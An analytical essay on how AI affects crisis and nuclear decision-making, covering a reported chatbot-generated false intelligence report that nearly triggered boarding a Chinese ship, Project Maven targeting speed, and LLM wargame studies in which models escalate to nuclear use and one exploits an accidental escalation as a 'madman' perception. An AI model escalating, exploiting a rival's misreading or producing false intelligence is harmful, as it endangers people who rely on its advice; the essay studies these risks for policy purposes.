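A warning from a company or a rival government is useful only if leaders have time to deal with it. They need to check whether it is true, consult people who may disagree, and tell the other side what they are doing. In October 1962 Kennedy had six days between learning of the missiles in Cuba and announcing his blockade. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that many of the most dangerous options came up early in the crisis and that Kennedy's team later dropped them. AI could leave leaders with less time to decide, or give them false information while they are deciding.

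### Where the time goes

AI Frontiers estimates that leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a missile attack and choose a response. It expects boost-glide weapons such as China's DF-27 and America's Dark Eagle, which use AI-assisted controls to steer around radars and defences, to cut this to less than ten. That probably overstates the change. Satellites would still detect the heat of the rocket that lifts the glider, so leaders would know early that something was coming, but not where it was going until later. Warnings were also very short in the 1970s, when Soviet submarines close to the East Coast could have hit Washington in roughly ten minutes.

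AI also helps armies and private firms find things faster. MizarVision, a Chinese company that analyses satellite images and the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast, claims that it "exposed" the refuelling patterns of American carrier groups before the 2026 war with Iran and that it follows American medium-range missiles across the Asia-Pacific in real time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the company does not reveal its customers or where its data come from, so these claims are best read as advertising. If they are even partly true, a government could see more quickly that its rival was not preparing an attack. But Kennedy could deliberate for six days because Moscow did not know he had the photographs. If a company had published them on the first day, he would have had to answer Congress and the Soviet Union immediately.

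The change is clearest in targeting, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) reviews. With Project Maven, the American military's AI system for identifying targets, an operator can reportedly approve 80 targets an hour instead of 30, which cuts the time for each from two minutes to 45 seconds. Journalists have described Maven operators clicking "Accept. Accept. Accept.", and Israeli officers in Gaza treating the output of a program called Lavender as if a person had made the decision. Ford, who ran arms-control policy at the State Department in 2020, says he cannot judge these reports from outside. They fit automation bias, the well-known tendency to accept a machine's answer even when there is reason to doubt it. Military writers distinguish a human "in the loop", who makes the decision, from one "on the loop", who watches a machine make it. With 45 seconds per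 target, an operator can easily go from deciding to watching without any change in the rules.

In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds, and software had generated hundreds of the coordinates, according to a Washington Post account cited by Military Times. An American missile also hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people. Sources told CNN that the military had used outdated intelligence that did not show the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials blame people for the strike. They may be right, since the CIA used faulty maps, not AI, when it picked the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a target in 1999. But people still have to check whether the intelligence is current. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project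 Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence, and also that the military had let its targeting specialists dwindle for two decades, as The Decoder reports. The software therefore sped up targeting when fewer people were left to check the targets.

Cyberattacks widen the gap between how quickly something happens and how quickly anyone can explain it. An AI agent can finish a break-in within hours, but the FBI took 25 days to blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its own agent had done in Australia. A president who had to respond the next morning would have to choose between waiting, which may look weak, and acting on a guess about who did it.

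### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, six days before Xi arrived at the White House, CNN published a story about a crisis that had nearly happened. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that had circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

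The report came from an analyst at US Special Operations Command. The analyst gave a chatbot intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined it with public information and classified intercepts, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it round the military. Commanders began to prepare an interception. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two others said military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake.

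CNN's account relies on four anonymous people. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific headquarters answered its questions, and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The news reports that retold the story differ on who caught the error. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) credit officials who re-examined the intelligence, while The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at Special Operations Command. The difference matters because the military's review worked, though very late, if officials caught the error, but there may have been no review at all if the analyst just happened to look again.

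One source's claim that the report "almost started a war" is an opinion about how China would have responded. The two countries did not fight in 2001 when a Chinese pilot died in the collision with an American spy plane, so a boarding in which nobody was hurt would probably have led only to a bitter dispute. The danger was that the crew might resist, or that a Chinese warship might be close enough to intervene. China's navy has patrolled the Gulf of Aden since 2008.

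The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because commanders are used to trusting reports in that format. Suppose, for illustration, that one suspicious ship in 1,000 carries weapons parts, and that an analyst's method always spots them but also flags one harmless cargo in 50. Among 1,000 ships there would be one correct report and about 20 false ones, so each report would have about a 5 per cent chance of being right. If a second analyst with different evidence and the same error rate agreed, the chance would rise to about 71 per cent. Rewriting the first report in official language leaves the chance at 5 per cent, but a commander who assumes that several people have checked an official-looking report may act as if it were 71 per cent.

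American intelligence made a similar mistake in 1993 without AI. It concluded that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship, Beijing denied the charge, and after weeks of argument inspectors searched the cargo in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. Washington declined to apologise. Chinese officials remember the *Yinhe* as an American humiliation, and in 2026 they would have found it hard to believe that a chatbot had caused a second false accusation.

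The *Yinhe* dispute lasted weeks, while the 2026 operation seems to have come close to launching before anyone reread the evidence. The public account doesn't explain the hurry. A cargo ship makes perhaps 15 knots, so unless it was about to reach port, the United States could have followed it for days while a second analyst read the manifest. In a nuclear alarm, commanders have only until the enemy's missiles arrive, but here American commanders seem to have set the deadline themselves.

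### Language models in simulated crises

Officers who use a chatbot to interpret intelligence may also ask it what to do next. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested what models might choose by having them play the leaders of invented countries in simulated crises. Most models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies.

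In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one and told only that player.

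In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and in two of those cases an accident had escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. Across more than 600 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other stepped back only a quarter of the time.

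GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of the eight that had a deadline. With a deadline, its typical peak of violence rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 450 marks the first tactical nuclear strike. These results may support the concern that shorter decision times encourage escalation, but Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes, so he cannot isolate the effect of time.

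The models also handled accidents badly. After one, Gemini chose to exploit the misunderstanding, writing that it would "leverage this 'madman' perception" to keep the ground it had gained. In a similar position in 1967, Johnson used the hotline to explain a military movement that Moscow might have misread.

This is partly due to the game's rules. Each turn, the side that had escalated more gained ground, and a side that got five points ahead won outright. A player who made a concession therefore lost ground and gained nothing, since the game had no allies to reassure and no voters to protect. Human players might have escalated under those rules too.

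A much larger study found models far less likely to choose nuclear war. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation, with different countries in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or strike between 8 and 23 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and no model chose a strike more than 1.9 per cent of the time.

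These figures are closer to Payne's than they look, because he counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 choices. If each choice carried a 1.9 per cent chance of a nuclear strike, about 45 per cent of games would contain at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's scoring and from how the two sides reacted to each other.

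Jensen and colleagues' result on consistency is more useful to an officer with a chatbot. They asked every model each question five times, shuffling the order of the options. In the escalation scenarios, the five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. An officer who asks once has no sign that the model might answer differently the next time.

Small changes in wording can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models play a board game as a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate, so launching always won. In an evenly balanced game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when the prompt was in English and 17 per cent when it was in Japanese. Five other models launched nearly every time in every language tested. Touchent did not test Chinese, so the study does not show whether staffs in Washington and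 Beijing would get different advice from the same model.

These simulations cannot show how a government would behave. No government proposes to let a model command its forces, and a model that chooses nuclear war in a game faces no real consequences. The models were also trained on a great deal of Cold War strategy, some of which treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Most importantly, the experiments leave out the tired human adviser who must decide how far to trust a model's recommendation. They are better evidence that a model's advice is unstable than that it is aggressive.

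AI Frontiers dismisses such studies because they assume that a leader would consult a machine about nuclear war or hand the decision to one, and it thinks no politician would do either. That argument is persuasive for launch orders, but the officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship were acting on what looked like an ordinary report, and had not decided to take a machine's advice.

### What the pledges cover

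In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Ford calls this "low-hanging fruit" because leaders don't want to give up their most important power. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made similar statements. According to AI Frontiers, a study of more than 9,000 AI projects that the Chinese military put out to bid found none that concerned nuclear decisions. The closest thing to an exception is Perimeter, a Soviet system that could apparently launch the remaining missiles if sensors detected nuclear strikes and it lost contact with the General Staff. Ford believes that Russia still has it in service.

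The Lima pledge does not cover the warnings, intelligence reports or conventional strikes that might lead a president to consider nuclear weapons. Ford worries most about conventional strikes. Software that looks for the quickest way to win a conventional battle might recommend hitting a headquarters or missile unit that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. After such a strike, Beijing could fear that it was losing its ability to retaliate, and an American who had approved the target in 45 seconds might not have known that it also served China's nuclear forces.

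The agreement that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 would go further, if Scott Bessent described it accurately. The day after the meeting, he told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also said in the interview that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes. Ships already carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow. Only a rule covering any decision would forbid them. The pledge as Bessent described it also includes no way to check compliance, and one is hard to imagine, since an inspector cannot see how carefully an officer read a screen.

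Intercepting the Chinese ship would have satisfied either version of the pledge, because a person asked the chatbot the question, people planned the operation, and people were going to carry it out. Biddle (2026) makes this point in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* against those who worry mainly about machines acting alone, since the error happened under direct human supervision. People also stopped the operation, but they did so by rereading the evidence, which neither version of the pledge requires.

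Narrower rules would have done more. The military could label every report that AI helped to write and name the sources behind each claim. It could also require a second analyst to read the original documents, without the chatbot's summary, before anyone boards a nuclear power's ship. CNN reports that different parts of the US government use different tools under different safety standards, with no single way to verify what AI produces. The United States could fix this without China's agreement, although each government would be safer if the other did the same.

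### Can AI buy time?

Ford makes the best case that AI could help. He believes that a president warned of an incoming attack would have only a few minutes to choose from a limited menu of prepared responses, and that the current system would struggle to draw up new plans in time if the president wanted to add or spare targets. He thinks an AI tool could draw up those plans and estimate how many civilians each would kill, which would let the president use more judgement than is possible today. Ford also doubts that AI can manage deterrence and escalation, which depend on the fears and hopes of particular people. The two views are consistent, because predicting how Xi would react to a strike, unlike estimating its damage, is not a calculation.

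AI could also shorten the work that comes before a decision. If officers take 12 minutes to assess a warning and AI cuts this to six, the minutes left for leaders would be as follows.

| | 25 minutes' warning | 9 minutes' warning |
|---|---|---|
| Officers assess the warning alone | 13 | None |
| Officers assess it with AI | 19 | 3 |

Leaders do better with AI in both columns. A program could compare satellite and radar data faster than the duty officers of November 1979, who took almost six minutes to declare that alarm false, and fatigue would not affect it at three in the morning. Software could also have helped in the ship case by checking the finished report against the manifest and flagging any claim the manifest did not support.

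This only works if the assessment is right. A system that merges every source into one conclusion can hide the kind of disagreement between sensors that exposed the false alarm of 1979. It also gives an enemy a single system to deceive, and AI Frontiers reports that recent Chinese wargames have rehearsed battles in which each side uses AI to try to distort what the other's AI perceives. Officers would do better with a tool that shows where the satellites and radars disagree than with one that gives a single probability of attack.

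Leaders also have to use the time AI saves them to deliberate. When Maven made targeting faster, commanders could have reviewed each target for longer, but the reported gain was in the number of targets. That made some military sense in a war with Iran. But in a dispute with China over a ship, the Navy would lose very little by spending an extra hour on the manifest, because the ship would move only about 15 nautical miles in that time.

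## Can crisis habits be learned before a crisis?

In 2026, American officers nearly boarded a Chinese ship without checking their evidence, though they probably had time to check it. Stopping to check, telling a rival what you are doing and leaving him a way out are all habits. The United States and the Soviet Union took decades to learn these habits, partly through scares that could have ended in nuclear war. The United States and China would be safer if they learned them before their first serious crisis over AI.

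### Simple and complex learning

The standard account of how the superpowers changed is Joseph Nye's *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), which distinguishes two ways a government can learn. In simple learning, it finds a better means to the same goal, as when an air force moves its bombers to safer bases so that it can win a nuclear war. In complex learning, it sees that its goals conflict, or that it cannot reach them, and changes its priorities, as when a government concludes that nobody can win a nuclear war and makes avoiding one its main aim.

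Nye examined five areas of the US–Soviet nuclear relationship and found that the degree of learning varied among them. His later paper, *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (Nye 2011), lists four areas in which the two governments had come to hold similar beliefs.

| Area | What both came to believe | An early joint step |
|---|---|---|
| Control of weapons | Accidents, false alarms and escalation could start a war nobody wanted | Hotline, 1963 |
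| Spread of weapons | Other countries might not keep imported nuclear technology peaceful | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| Arms race | The race was volatile, costly and risky | SALT agreements, 1972 |
| Destructive power | Nobody could win a nuclear war | Reagan–Gorbachev statement, 1985 |

The later list omits one area, the structure of each side's nuclear forces. Moscow kept building the large, accurate land-based missiles that worried American strategists most.

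Soviet and American leaders did much of their learning separately. Khrushchev recalled that when he became party leader and learned the facts about nuclear weapons, he could not sleep for several days. He slept again once he was convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons". American leaders drew a similar conclusion from their own hydrogen bomb tests. About 30 years passed before Reagan and Gorbachev stated this belief together.

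Learning was also uneven within each government. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who had built up the American bomber force, told a civilian adviser that if he saw the Soviets massing their planes, he would destroy them on the ground. When the adviser protested that this was not national policy, LeMay replied that it was his policy. In Moscow in 1965, one Soviet general said it was a dangerous illusion to think nuclear war could be an instrument of politics, while a lieutenant colonel warned that soldiers who stopped believing in victory would be morally disarmed.

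Talks helped close some of these gaps. Early in the SALT negotiations, Soviet generals complained that the Americans kept discussing military secrets in front of the civilians in the Soviet delegation, who learned a good deal about their own country's weapons this way. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, thought contact with Americans would turn Soviet officers into "something more than just martinets".

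### From Berlin to the Barents Sea

In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, then let the deadline pass. He repeated the demand in 1961, and that August East Germany began to wall off the western half of the city. On 27 October American and Soviet tanks faced each other across a Berlin street for about 16 hours. Then Kennedy sent Khrushchev a private message, and both sides pulled back a few metres at a time, the Soviets first. The two leaders had found a way to back down without either admitting it. Some historians think Khrushchev also concluded that Kennedy would give way under pressure, which may have encouraged him to send missiles to Cuba.

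Kennedy saw photographs of the Cuban missile sites on 16 October 1962, the first of the crisis's thirteen days. Many of his advisers at first wanted to bomb the sites. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade, using the milder term "quarantine", and warned that he would answer a nuclear missile launched from Cuba with a full retaliatory strike on the Soviet Union. Soviet ships approached the blockade line and then changed course. But work on the sites sped up, and the United States gathered more than 100,000 troops in Florida for a possible invasion.

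The worst day was Saturday, 27 October. Without permission from Moscow, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2, killing its pilot. Another U-2 strayed over Siberia. American warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. The next morning Khrushchev announced he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

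Kennedy and Khrushchev had both seen their own forces do dangerous things that they had not ordered. Katzenstein (2025) argues in *The Missiles of 1962* that by the end of the crisis both dreaded an inadvertent nuclear war and were working to prevent one. The United States had a 17-to-1 advantage in nuclear weapons, so a simple calculation of strength would have predicted a bolder Kennedy. In a speech at American University in June 1963, he said that nuclear powers must avoid forcing an opponent to choose between humiliation and nuclear war. The speech helped open the way to the Limited Test Ban Treaty that August. Khrushchev accepted the treaty and the hotline.

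The people around them drew other conclusions. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told the American negotiator John McCloy that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and by 1972 the Soviet Union had increased its intercontinental missiles from a few dozen to about 1,500. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said the two sides had been eyeball to eyeball and the Soviets had blinked. Because the promise about Turkey stayed secret, most American officials believed him and concluded that firmness had worked. The full bargain became public only in the late 1980s.

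The main agreements on preventing accidents came nine and ten years after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first, the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, on 30 September 1971. The U.S. State Department's narrative of the agreement lists the fears behind it, including a technical malfunction, a human failure, a misinterpreted incident and an unauthorised act. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, each side pledged to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, to notify the other immediately of certain dangerous events, and to give notice of some missile launches. They were to use the hotline when they needed prompt clarification.

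The 1971 agreement also let either government ask the other for information about an unexplained nuclear incident. Neither Washington nor Beijing has published a similar provision for the AI channel. But signing the 1971 agreement did not fully give the Americans the habit of notifying Moscow. Eight years later, Moscow still seems to have learned of the November 1979 false alarm from the newspapers. The agreement required notification when a warning system detected unidentified objects, and American officials could argue that there had been no object.

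In the 1960s American and Soviet ships often shadowed each other at close range, and in May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs needed only two sessions of nine days each because they discussed practical matters and avoided political attention. The U.S. Naval Institute records that the Soviet navy's commander, Sergei Gorshkov, and the American navy secretary, John Warner, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

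Under the agreement, each navy gave three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, and reported incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals. The two sides also met every year to review how the rules were working. Within a year, officers at the first review found a gap in the agreement by going through what had happened at sea. The review led to a protocol in May 1973 in which, the Federation of American Scientists notes, each side promised not to stage mock attacks on the other's non-military ships.

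The arrangement came under strain when relations soured. Between 11 and 18 April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American officials counted six Soviet violations against the *Harlan County*, an American ship watching an exercise in the Barents Sea, and protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. After two more incidents that month, the U.S. Navy's chief, Admiral Thomas Hayward, considered postponing the annual review due in Moscow on 12 May, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022). The reviews continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Decades later, the U.S. Navy was still going through the past year's encounters with the Russians, and it said the pandemic was the reason no session took place in 2020.

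### Did the superpowers really change their minds?

A change in policy does not prove that learning took place. The Soviet Union may have signed the agreements of the early 1970s because its arsenal had caught up with the American one and it could negotiate as an equal. It may have accepted the 1963 test ban partly because it was quarrelling with China, which wanted its own bomb. *Back from the Brink* (Weil, 2011), an undergraduate thesis on Khrushchev, compares three theories of learning with rival explanations of this kind, including domestic politics.

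The preamble to the 1991 START I treaty described stronger strategic stability as an interest the United States and the Soviet Union shared. But *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that during the 1980s each side used its own version of strategic stability to promote a competing plan for arms control. If so, the two sides used the same term for different goals, and Trump and Xi may be doing the same with the "strategic stability" they have endorsed.

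The evidence for simple learning is strong, since both governments adopted hotlines, notices and rules at sea that they had not used before. The evidence for complex learning is weaker, except on the main point: both governments came to believe that a nuclear war would be a disaster for them. That belief was enough to make the hotlines, notices and rules worth having.

### Learning about something that keeps changing

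Measured in years, Washington and Beijing have moved quickly on AI. States took about two decades to reach the first cooperative nuclear agreements, according to *Controlling Cyber Conflict* (Nye, 2017). Nye dated the cyber problem from the late 1990s, when economies and armed forces came to depend on the internet, rather than from the internet's invention. A comparable starting date for AI is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

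| Step | Nuclear weapons, from 1945 | US–China AI, from late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal or talks | 1 year (Baruch Plan) | 1½ years (Geneva) |
| A crisis that frightened both leaders | 17 years (Cuba) | None yet |
| Emergency line | 18 years | Agreed after 4 years, with no published procedure |
| Duty to report accidents | 26 years | None yet |
| Rules with a yearly review | 27 years | None yet |
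| Joint statement that nobody can win | 40 years | None yet |

The US and China agreed to an emergency line so soon because they could copy an existing one. In Nye's terms this is simple learning, because they adopted a new means without changing their goals. The journalist Siobhan Kennedy reported in *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) that Trump has said "whoever wins AI, wins".

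Copying the Cold War timetable from here would be useless, because a lesson about AI goes out of date much faster than a lesson about missiles. Suppose half of what officials know about a technology stops being true every *h* years, and they need *d* years to turn a lesson into an agreement. The share of the lesson that still holds when they sign is

2^(−*d*/*h*).

The Minuteman III missile entered service in 1970 and is still in its silos, so *h*, the time it takes for half of a lesson to go out of date, might be 20 years for missiles. About 71 per cent of what was learned in the Cuban missile crisis would then still have applied ten years later. If *h* for frontier models is one year, 84 per cent of a lesson still applies after three months, half after one year and 0.1 per cent after ten years. These values of *h* are invented, but they suggest pursuing the lessons that last longest. Knowledge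 of how a particular model breaks into networks may be out of date by the time diplomats agree a text, while knowledge of which office in Beijing answers at night, or how long an American company takes to admit a mistake, should last for years.

The United States and China have not had a shock in common. Siobhan Kennedy suggested calling the events of 2026 the "Bay of Bots" crisis, but neither Trump nor Xi had to wonder that September whether there would be a war. Each government has instead had its own shocks. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, says that Beijing was at first cool to American proposals for AI safety talks, then gradually came to see no great harm in them. The Trump administration at first mocked the subject. Gewirtz attributes its change of mind to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude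 Mythos.

This looks much like the 1950s, when Moscow and Washington separately came to fear the hydrogen bomb. This is also the best evidence that a government can learn about AI without a disaster, since American officials took Mythos seriously without anyone having died. But a government that learns alone may learn only that it wants the weapon. For example, an official in Beijing could study the same model and conclude that China needs one too.

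Turnover also makes crisis habits hard to keep. Gromyko was Soviet foreign minister from 1957 to 1985, Dobrynin was ambassador in Washington from 1962 to 1986, and Gorshkov ran the Soviet navy for almost 30 years, so all three remembered the Cuban missile crisis from their time in office. The State Department post behind the Geneva AI talks lasted only until the next administration. Xi has been in power since 2012, which gives China more continuity at the top, but Li Shangfu lasted about seven months as defence minister.

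Two countries might draw different lessons from the same crisis. *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia* (Khan and Jacobs, 2014) describes how India and Pakistan did so after their military standoff of 2001 and 2002. India concluded that mobilising its army could force Pakistan to change its behaviour, and then planned for faster attacks. Pakistan concluded that its own mobilisation and nuclear weapons had deterred India. Khan and Jacobs think both lessons were exaggerated, and ask whether outside intervention had ended the crisis.

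An armed boarding of the Chinese ship could likewise have taught Washington and Beijing different lessons. The Americans might have concluded that they needed a procedure for checking a chatbot's work. The Chinese might have concluded that the US Navy will board their ships based on a chatbot's output, and started sending escorts. Both conclusions would have been reasonable, but the escorts would have made the next boarding more dangerous.

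### Practice without a catastrophe

Cold War strategists had no experience of nuclear war to check their theories against. Alain Enthoven, a young civilian at the Pentagon in the early 1960s, once ended an argument over war plans by telling a general, "I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." AI incidents are more like the cyberattacks that Nye wrote about in 2011, which are common, varied and mostly small, so officials can study real cases. In 2026 alone, a good number of these cases involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

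Incident reports are therefore the most promising material. American and Chinese engineers could meet once a year, as the navies did, to discuss a list of the past year's cases, with a promise not to publicise the discussion. They could review a break-in hour by hour and ask what each government would have thought if it had been the victim. The US–China maritime talks already review encounters at sea in this way. Private ownership makes this harder with AI. Nye observed that firms have a financial reason to hide intrusions, which leaves governments short of data. An AI company has even more reason to hide an intrusion by its own model. The two governments could start with incidents that the companies have already published.

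Nye would also start with trouble that third parties cause. For cyber conflict, he recommended beginning with criminals and terrorists. The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty benefited both Moscow and Washington, and they came before any limit on the superpowers' own missiles. A gang that uses a stolen American model against Chinese banks, or a Chinese open-weight model against American banks, is a better first case for an AI review than anything either country's military has done.

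Joint exercises let officials make mistakes when nothing is at stake. A war game can change minds even if a government plays it alone. Katzenstein cites Proud Prophet, a secret American war game in 1983 whose players included senior Pentagon officials, to illustrate how hard it is to escape escalation. The closest precedent for a joint effort may be from the end of 1999, when people feared that old computers would misread the year 2000 and perhaps produce false missile alarms. Russian officers went to an air force base in Colorado and watched the American warning data with American officers. On New Year's Eve, Russia fired short-range missiles at Chechnya, and the officers in Colorado could see where the missiles were going.

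Washington and Beijing could rehearse their response to a smaller emergency, such as an escaped AI agent in a provincial power company. If the Americans played Beijing and the Chinese played Washington, each team would have to explain why it had stayed silent for a day, or why it had left a software flaw out of its warning. Both governments would worry about revealing how they make decisions. Using invented countries and civilian officials would reduce that risk, but using only civilians would leave out the military officers who most need the practice. Nye urged Americans to involve the Chinese military in talks on cyber cooperation because soldiers and civilians in the same government do not learn the same lessons at the same speed.

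**Track II dialogues**, in which unofficial experts from rival countries meet, have the best record so far. Nye credits the Pugwash Conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists met from 1957, with reinforcing what governments were learning. On AI, Brookings held talks with Tsinghua University for five years before the 2024 Biden–Xi pledge on nuclear launch decisions, and says they laid the groundwork for it. Brookings has an interest in saying so, and the pledge did not require either leader to give up anything he wanted. Still, the officials who drafted it had earlier discussions to draw on.

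Peter Lavoy, an American specialist on South Asia whom Khan and Jacobs quote, thinks such meetings help because participants, free of the constraints on diplomats, can explain how they see the same facts differently. In *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, scholars from Tongji and Fudan universities and an Alibaba researcher discussed the need for shared terminology and what companies could add from their own experience. Shared terms would help on an incident channel where one side says "SI" and the other "AI". The weakness of Track II is that the people who learn from it are rarely on duty, so their understanding is of little use in a crisis unless the duty officer can reach them.

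The easiest way to learn crisis habits before a crisis is from past experience. *The Path to AI Arms Control*, by Henry Kissinger and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison and available on Kissinger's website, drew on the nuclear age to urge Biden and Xi to discuss AI face to face in San Francisco in November 2023. The Geneva talks followed. *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, from Stanford's security research centre CISAC, argues that governments should start early this time because stability took decades to achieve after Hiroshima.

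Nye was more guarded about AI than his theory might suggest. In a 2024 column, which Arab News carried as *AI demands new thinking when it comes to national security*, he wrote that nuclear precedents suggest "some paths" for AI, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the main nuclear suppliers' 1978 agreement to restrain their most sensitive exports. He also reported little optimism about AI arms control at that summer's meeting of the Aspen Strategy Group, a group of former officials and experts that he co-chaired. The meeting's main conclusion was that governments needed to move faster. Nye died in 2025, before there was an incident channel to assess.

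The experience of India and Pakistan shows how little borrowing Cold War practices may achieve. Both countries could study the history of the Cold War when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998, but within a year they were fighting over Kargil, in Kashmir. Khan and Jacobs found that scholars in both countries knew the Cold War models but doubted that they fitted. Indian scholars pointed out that the models were not designed for an opponent willing to use terrorism. The two countries' communication arrangements helped prevent misunderstandings in peacetime but did not contain crises.

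### Learning to take risks

A crisis can leave people more reckless. After a militant attack in 2016, India sent soldiers a short way into Pakistani-held Kashmir. In 2019 it bombed a target in Pakistan proper, and in May 2025 it struck across Pakistan with missiles. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Indian responses that grew in intensity and scope over these three crises, and Pakistani responses that grew stronger in 2019 and 2025. Each government seems to have learned that it could go further than last time without a nuclear war.

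A planner who sees several crises pass safely can reasonably conclude that the risk of nuclear war is low, and still be wrong. Suppose he begins by thinking it equally likely that each crisis carries a 1 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war. If five crises pass safely, he should be about 74 per cent confident that the lower figure is right. But if the true figure is 20 per cent, there was still about a one-in-three chance that all five would pass safely, and the sixth still carries a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war.

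India and Pakistan also had outside help. In *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, Yusuf and Zeb (2026) examine five crises that American mediation helped to end. They conclude that the only smart policy is to prevent crises. Washington and Beijing have more reason to take that advice, because no third country is strong enough to mediate between them as the United States did in South Asia.

Governments also forget the lessons of past crises. Katzenstein writes that the leaders of 1962 advised their successors to avoid any major crisis that might spiral out of control, and that this advice "has largely been forgotten". This can happen within one career. Twenty-one years after the Cuban missile crisis, during Able Archer 83, Leonard Perroots had only instinct to guide his response to the Soviet alert.

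In *Nuclear Learning*, the arms-control writer Michael Krepon found that people in his field usually traced their commitment to public fears in their youth, such as those over Cold War crises or fallout from nuclear tests, and to professors who passed on what they had learned. Officials now in their thirties grew up without those fears. A yearly review would help with this too, because a new official on the AI desk would have to read about the past year's incidents before meeting the other side, regardless of what he had been taught about the Cuban missile crisis.
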